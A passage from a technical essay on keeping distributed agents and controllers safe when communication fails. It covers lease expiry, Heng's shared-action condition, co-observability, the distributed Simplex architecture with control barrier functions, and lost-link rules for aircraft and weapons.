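Existing agent systems often allow much longer delays. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025) reports that some access tokens remain valid for hours and that one protocol recommends short lifetimes but does not require them. At 100 actions a minute, a stolen token with three hours left permits 18,000 actions.

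An agent can hold separate leases for different actions. D's agents could read logs under a one-day lease and wipe disks under a 65-minute lease, so that a long partition stops only the dangerous work. If a system can't safely halt, lease expiry is unsafe whatever the lease length.

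## When refusing to act is not safe

An enforcer that lacks information can keep a limit on disk wipes by refusing every request. Like automatic shutdown, this relies on the agents' work being able to stop without harm. In some systems it can't. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and a power controller that leaves its settings alone may let the voltage climb until equipment fails. The designers of such a system have to choose in advance what an isolated controller does when it is in doubt, and check that this action is safe in every situation the controller might be in.

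### The airtanker's dilemma

Dunn and Goodloe's proposed safety rule for firefighting aircraft forbids a drop unless recent data shows that ground crews are at least 100 feet outside the drop zone. Large tankers in the United States typically release their load about 250 feet above the treetops. In 2018, an unexpectedly powerful drop from a Boeing 747 knocked down an 87-foot Douglas fir, killing one firefighter and injuring three others.

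Holding the drop can also kill people, because a fire may be closing in on the crew that the rule is meant to protect. Suppose smoke blocks the crew's GPS signal. If the crew is inside the drop zone, the tanker must hold its load, but if the crew is outside the zone and the fire is approaching, the tanker must drop now. The tanker's computers have the same data in both cases, so any fixed rule will be wrong in one of them.

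### When look-alike situations share a safe action

Heng states the general condition. Let C(x) be the set of valid actions in situation x, and let Ω(x) be what the controller observes there. A policy π picks one action for each observation. A policy that is valid in every situation exists if and only if, for every observation y,

⋂ C(x) ≠ ∅, taken over all situations x with Ω(x) = y.

In words, all the situations that look alike to the controller must have at least one valid action in common.

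To prove this, first take a policy that is always valid. It takes the same action, π(y), in every situation that produces the observation y, so π(y) must be valid in all of them and therefore belongs to the intersection. Conversely, if the intersection is nonempty for every observation, a policy that picks any action from it is always valid. Heng notes that the idea has a long history in reinforcement learning and distributed computing. The proofs about isolated sites use the same idea when they compare executions that one site can't tell apart.

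Under the daily limit of 100 changes, refusal is valid whatever the other sites have done, so the intersection always contains it. The same is true of any rule that only forbids things. If a rule also requires action in some situations, C(x) excludes refusal in those situations, and the designer has to look for another shared action. No shared action exists for the tanker with no position data.

#### What helps when there is no shared action

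Choosing at random helps very little, as was the case with the last unit of an allowance. If k situations look the same to the agent and no action is valid in more than one of them, its chance of acting correctly in the worst case is at most 1/k, which is one half for the tanker.

New information helps much more. Heng shows that a hint of b bits raises this ceiling to 1/⌈k/2ᵇ⌉, so one bit is enough to tell two situations apart. For the tanker, that bit could be a message that the crew is clear. Dunn and Goodloe report that firefighters sometimes relay important messages through aircraft, which usually have a better line of sight to the ground than crews have to one another.

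More reasoning does not make up for the missing fact. Heng gave a language model 40 tasks in which three teams had committed, reverted and reapplied changes to a shared setting, and the model had to work out which version was current. It solved all 40 when it could see the last event. When that event was hidden, three different histories produced the same log, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. Extra reasoning, reviewer roles and majority votes produced scores of 12 to 17 out of 40, none significantly better than chance. Adding one sentence that stated the event brought the score back to 40.

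The condition also suggests a better rule for old data than Dunn and Goodloe's fixed cutoff of 30 seconds. Suppose people on foot cover at most 10 feet per second. If they were d feet outside the zone t seconds ago, they are now at least d − 10t feet outside it, and the drop is valid in every possible situation as long as

d − 10t ≥ 100.

For a crew last seen 500 feet away, the tanker can use the data for 40 seconds. For a crew last seen 150 feet away, it can use the data for only 5. The original rule is too lax for nearby crews, because it allows a drop when data 29 seconds old put someone 110 feet away, and that person could have reached the zone since. (Crews in vehicles would need a higher speed in the formula.)

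If no shared action exists and no new information will arrive in time, somebody has to choose which error to risk. The theorem offers no guidance here, since it counts every invalid action alike. If p is the probability that someone is in the zone, dropping has the lower expected harm when

p × (harm from a bad drop) < (1 − p) × (harm from a missed drop).

If p is 10%, the tanker should drop only if a missed drop would do more than one-ninth as much harm as a bad one. These figures are hard to estimate in the smoke, which is a reason to set the rule before the flight.

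### Several controllers with partial views

A single controller needs enough information to choose an action. With several controllers, it also matters which controller can stop which actions. In *Think globally, act locally*, Rudie and Wonham (1992) studied local controllers that must together meet a specification for the whole system. They found a necessary and sufficient condition for such controllers to exist, centered on a property called *co-observability*.

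In their model, a system produces a sequence of events. Each controller observes some kinds of event and can block some kinds. An event that several controllers can block happens only if none of them blocks it. The specification divides all possible sequences into legal and illegal ones. In the simplest version of the problem, the controllers must prevent every illegal sequence and leave every legal one possible, so blocking too much is also a failure. The model therefore suits systems in which refusing to act can do harm.

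A specification is co-observable if, whenever an event must be prevented, some controller that can block it can also tell from its own observations that it must. Rudie and Willems (1993), in *The Computational Complexity of Decentralized Discrete-Event Control Problems*, give a formal definition for two controllers. Write Pᵢ(s) for the part of a history s that controller i observes. Leaving aside a clause about which sequences count as finished tasks, co-observability fails if there is a legal history s and a next event σ such that:

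- σ can happen after s but would be illegal;
- for every controller i that can block σ, there is another legal history sᵢ with Pᵢ(sᵢ) = Pᵢ(s), after which σ would be legal.

Each of these controllers has to let σ through after its own look-alike history, so it also lets σ through after s. Nobody blocks σ, and the illegal event happens. (The specification must also be *controllable*, which means that events nobody can block never turn a legal sequence into an illegal one.)

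#### A rule that passes and a rule that fails

Suppose a dam's spillway gate opens automatically when the reservoir is high, unless either of two controllers blocks it. Blocking it unnecessarily may let water overtop the dam. The gate releases water towards two ponds. Controller 1 can detect only whether pond 1 is full, and controller 2 only whether pond 2 is full.

If the channel always splits the water evenly, the gate must stay shut when either pond is full. If it sends the water to whichever pond has room, the gate can open unless both are full.

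| Ponds that are full | Controller 1 sees | Controller 2 sees | Even split | Water goes where there is room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Room | Room | Let it open | Let it open |
| Pond 1 | Full | Room | Block | Let it open |
| Pond 2 | Room | Full | Block | Let it open |
| Both | Full | Full | Block | Block |

The even-split rule passes. Each controller blocks the gate when its own pond is full, and no row of the table goes wrong.

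The other rule fails in the last row. Controller 1 detects that its pond is full but can't tell whether pond 2 has room, in which case the gate must open. Controller 2 has the same problem with pond 1. Neither can block the gate from opening, so the ponds flood. The daily total fails the merge test for a similar reason.

Controller 1 could fix this with one message reporting that pond 1 is full, so that controller 2 can block the gate when its own pond is full too. If the link between them may fail, the designer can instead try changing the default, so that the gate stays shut unless at least one controller orders it to open. Each controller gives the order when its own pond has room. If both ponds are full, neither gives it, so the rule that failed before now works without any messages between the controllers.

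But the reversed default violates the even-split rule. Under that rule, the gate should open only if both ponds have room, and neither controller can tell whether they do. No single default suits every rule, so a designer should test both defaults before concluding that the controllers need a link.

### Can a computer check the condition?

Co-observability can be checked fairly quickly for two controllers and an exact specification. Rudie and Willems build a machine that follows the true history through the system and the specification, along with one look-alike history for each controller. Co-observability fails if and only if this machine can reach a failure state. If the system and the specification have ten states each, the machine has at most 10⁴ + 1 = 10,001 states to search.

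Each extra controller adds another look-alike history and, in this example, multiplies the number of states by ten, so ten controllers would need about 10¹² states. *Deciding Co-observability is PSPACE-Complete* shows that the general problem is among the hardest that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory. Nobody expects a fast method that works for every case.

A positive answer shows that the controllers exist but doesn't provide them. Rudie and Willems show that no polynomial-time algorithm can construct them in every case where they exist. If the designer specifies a minimum and a maximum set of permitted sequences instead of one exact set, no polynomial-time algorithm can even decide whether controllers exist, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

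Refusing to act can leave a task unfinished, but requiring the system to be able to finish makes local controllers much harder to design. According to *Computation of Controllable and Coobservable Sublanguages in Decentralized Supervisory Control via Communication* (2015), an algorithm can decide whether local controllers exist if they only have to keep the system safe. If the system must also always be able to finish its task, a requirement called nonblocking, the problem becomes undecidable, meaning no algorithm answers it correctly in every case.

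Communication helps only if messages arrive in time. Tripakis (2004), in *Decentralized Control of Discrete-Event Systems with Bounded or Unbounded Delay Communication*, compared what two controllers can do under different networks. In that framework, whether suitable controllers exist is undecidable if they can't communicate or if any number of events may happen before a message arrives. If at most k events can happen first, a related problem about observation is decidable. Tripakis also found an infinite hierarchy of control problems, in which controllers on a faster network can solve problems that those on a slower one can't.

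Designers can still prove that a particular system is safe. An undecidability result rules out a program that settles every case, and in practice designers choose systems with enough structure for a proof by hand.

### Sensors in place of messages

Physical systems often have such structure, because controllers can see one another without a network. Suppose two vehicles approach each other on a single-lane track at 10 m/s. Each takes 0.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 5 m/s². To stop, each needs

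10 × 0.5 + 10² / (2 × 5) = 5 + 10 = 15 metres.

The drivers have agreed in advance that each must always be able to stop within its own half of the gap. When the gap has shrunk to 30 metres, both start to stop, and they come to rest at the midpoint without having exchanged a message. (In practice the rule would include a few metres to spare.)

The rule divides the gap as escrow divides an allowance, and wastes some of it in the same way. If one vehicle is travelling at only 5 m/s, it needs 2.5 + 2.5 = 5 metres to stop. Together the two vehicles need 20 metres, so they could safely wait until the gap was that small. Under the equal division, the faster one has to begin stopping at 30 metres, which leaves 10 metres of the slower one's half unused.

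Each vehicle needs only its own speed and the size of the gap, both of which it can measure. An isolated enforcer at A has no comparable way to measure how many disks D has wiped. A camera keeps working when the radio fails, though fog can obscure its view, and each vehicle must detect the other from at least 30 metres away. Both vehicles must also follow the rule, since one that has stopped at the midpoint can't prevent the other from driving into it.

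### The distributed Simplex architecture

The original Simplex architecture lets a machine use software that nobody has proved safe. This software, the *advanced controller*, normally runs the machine. A simpler *baseline controller*, which engineers have verified, can take over whenever the advanced controller's next command might lead to danger. A small verified program, the *decision module*, switches between them. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Roy and colleagues, 2022) extends this design from one controller to a group of agents. Each agent has its own copy of all three parts and uses only its own state and that of its neighbours.

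The system switches to the baseline controller instead of refusing to act. A moving robot that does nothing continues at the same speed, so its safe default has to be an active manoeuvre such as braking or turning away.

#### Control barrier functions

The design measures safety with a *control barrier function*, h, which assigns a number to each state. The number is zero or positive in *recoverable* states, from which the baseline controller can keep the system safe, and negative in all others. A safe command must satisfy

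dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. If α(h) = h/2, for example, a margin of 10 may shrink by at most 5 per second, and a margin of 2 by at most 1. A margin of zero may not shrink at all, so a system that starts in a recoverable state stays in one.

For two robots a distance D apart, closing at a relative speed v, with maximum braking a and minimum separation d, Mehmood and colleagues use

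h = √(4a(D − d)) − v.

The square root is the highest closing speed from which the robots can still brake in time, and h is how far their closing speed is below that limit. The two vehicles on the track are closing at 20 m/s, so the formula gives 20² / (4 × 5) = 20 metres for braking, which is the sum of their two 10-metre braking distances.

The condition on h limits the commands of both robots together. Mehmood and colleagues write it as P·uᵢ + Q·uⱼ ≤ b, where uᵢ and uⱼ are the commands, and divide it into two local conditions:

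P·uᵢ ≤ b/2 and Q·uⱼ ≤ b/2.

If each robot stays within half of the limit b, their total stays within b. With b = 10, this rule forbids one robot from using 7 while the other uses 1, even though the total of 8 would be safe. Mehmood and colleagues accept this restriction because it saves the robots several rounds of messages.

#### The switching rule

At every time step, each agent's decision module predicts what will happen if the agent carries out the advanced controller's command while its neighbours take the worst possible actions. If any margin could fall below zero within the step, the baseline controller takes over. It picks the command that increases the margins fastest, giving the most weight to the smallest margins, and stays within the agent's half of every condition. To prevent constant switching, control returns to the advanced controller only when the margins would stay positive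 for several steps even if every agent, including this one, took the worst possible actions.

The safety proof goes one step at a time. An agent uses its advanced controller only if the next state is predicted to be recoverable. If it is using its baseline controller, it keeps to its half of each condition. A neighbour in baseline mode keeps to the other half, and a neighbour in advanced mode has already allowed for this agent's worst command. The next state is therefore recoverable in every case, and the same argument applies to each later step.

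#### When the baseline controller has no safe command

This proof has a gap that matters for any safe default. A robot in a crowd must satisfy one condition for each neighbour, and there may be no command that satisfies them all. This is a physical case of Heng's empty intersection. In the earlier conference version, Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues stated the safety theorem without mentioning this case. The 2022 version adds the assumption that the baseline controller always has a permitted command.

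The 2022 version also adds an earlier warning. The decision module measures how much room the conditions leave for a command and switches to the baseline controller when that room falls below a threshold. Mehmood and colleagues tested this on simulated flocks of 30 robots, with 100 runs for each rule.

| Switching rule | Runs with a collision | Time under baseline control |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 27 | 4.79% |
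| Early switch, threshold 15 | 1 | 6.80% |
| Early switch, threshold 30 | 0 | 9.38% |

Mehmood and colleagues attribute the collisions to moments when no permitted command existed. Such moments made up only about 0.02% of the states under baseline control with the original rule, yet more than a quarter of the runs included a collision. The early switch produced no collisions in 100 runs, but that result is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%, and they leave a formal guarantee to future work.

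#### Flocks, rovers and a power grid

The problem did not arise in smaller flocks of 15 robots. The advanced controller followed three simple rules (keep apart, stay together, match your neighbours' speed) that don't guarantee safe distances. When it ran the flock alone, there were distance violations during the first 42 seconds of the 50-second simulations. With the Simplex design, the robots kept the minimum distance in all 100 runs and spent only 3.44% of the time under baseline control. When the baseline controller ran the flock alone, the robots stayed safe but drifted out of each other's sensing range, and the flock broke up.

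Another simulation sent eight ground rovers through four waypoints each, on routes that would have made them collide. The advanced controller steered each rover toward its next waypoint without accounting for the others. The decision modules intervened where paths crossed, and all eight rovers stayed apart.

The third simulation is the closest to the case of the power controller that does nothing. In a small electricity grid cut off from the main supply, the advanced controller held the power settings at their normal values, and the voltage went outside its safe limits within the two-second simulation. With the Simplex design, the baseline controller changed the settings as the voltage neared the upper limit, and the voltage stayed in range. This safety rule was a local invariant because each controller's limit applied only to the voltage at its own point in the grid.

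#### What the guarantee assumes

The proof requires all agents to have the same physical characteristics, follow the design, start in a recoverable state and update at the same moment. Mehmood and colleagues tested the design only in simulation.

The assumption most relevant to a partition is that each agent has accurate information about its neighbours. In the flocking experiment, robots sense exact positions and velocities within a range r, which must satisfy

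r > 2vη + v²/a + d,

where v is now the top speed of a single robot and η is the time between decisions. For the two vehicles on the track, with η equal to the 0.5-second reaction time, the formula gives 10 + 20 = 30 metres plus the minimum separation. The 15-robot flock needed 3.75 units and had 4, so it had little to spare.

Mehmood and colleagues allow agents to obtain this information by sensing or by direct communication, but only sensing still works when the link is cut. If robots learn their neighbours' positions by radio, a partition removes the data the decision module needs, and the proof no longer applies.

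### Rules for lost communications

Aviation has long dealt with machines that lose contact and can't simply stop. Operators of large uncrewed aircraft program a *lost-link procedure* before take-off. If the control link fails, the aircraft might fly to a chosen point, circle there in case the link returns, and then go home or land. Because the procedure fixes the route in advance, air traffic controllers who have a copy can predict the aircraft's movements and keep other aircraft out of the way, even though nobody can command it. In the United States, the aircraft can also broadcast transponder code 7400 to signal a lost link.

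A preset route is safe only if it suits every situation in which the link may fail. An aircraft that flies straight home is a hazard if a storm or a firefighting operation now lies in its path. Onboard sensors can help, as they do for the two vehicles.

Weapons need a different kind of rule because the main danger is what they might attack. The original 2012 version of Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, required designers to ensure that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms do not select and attack new targets on their own if communications degrade or fail. These weapons are meant to attack only targets that a human operator has selected.

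This rule fixes the permitted targets when the link fails but leaves open what the platform does next, so a drone still needs a lost-link procedure for where to fly. The rule also doesn't cancel the operator's earlier selections. If civilians approach a selected target after the link fails, the operator can't withdraw the order, and only a time limit or an onboard check could stop the attack.
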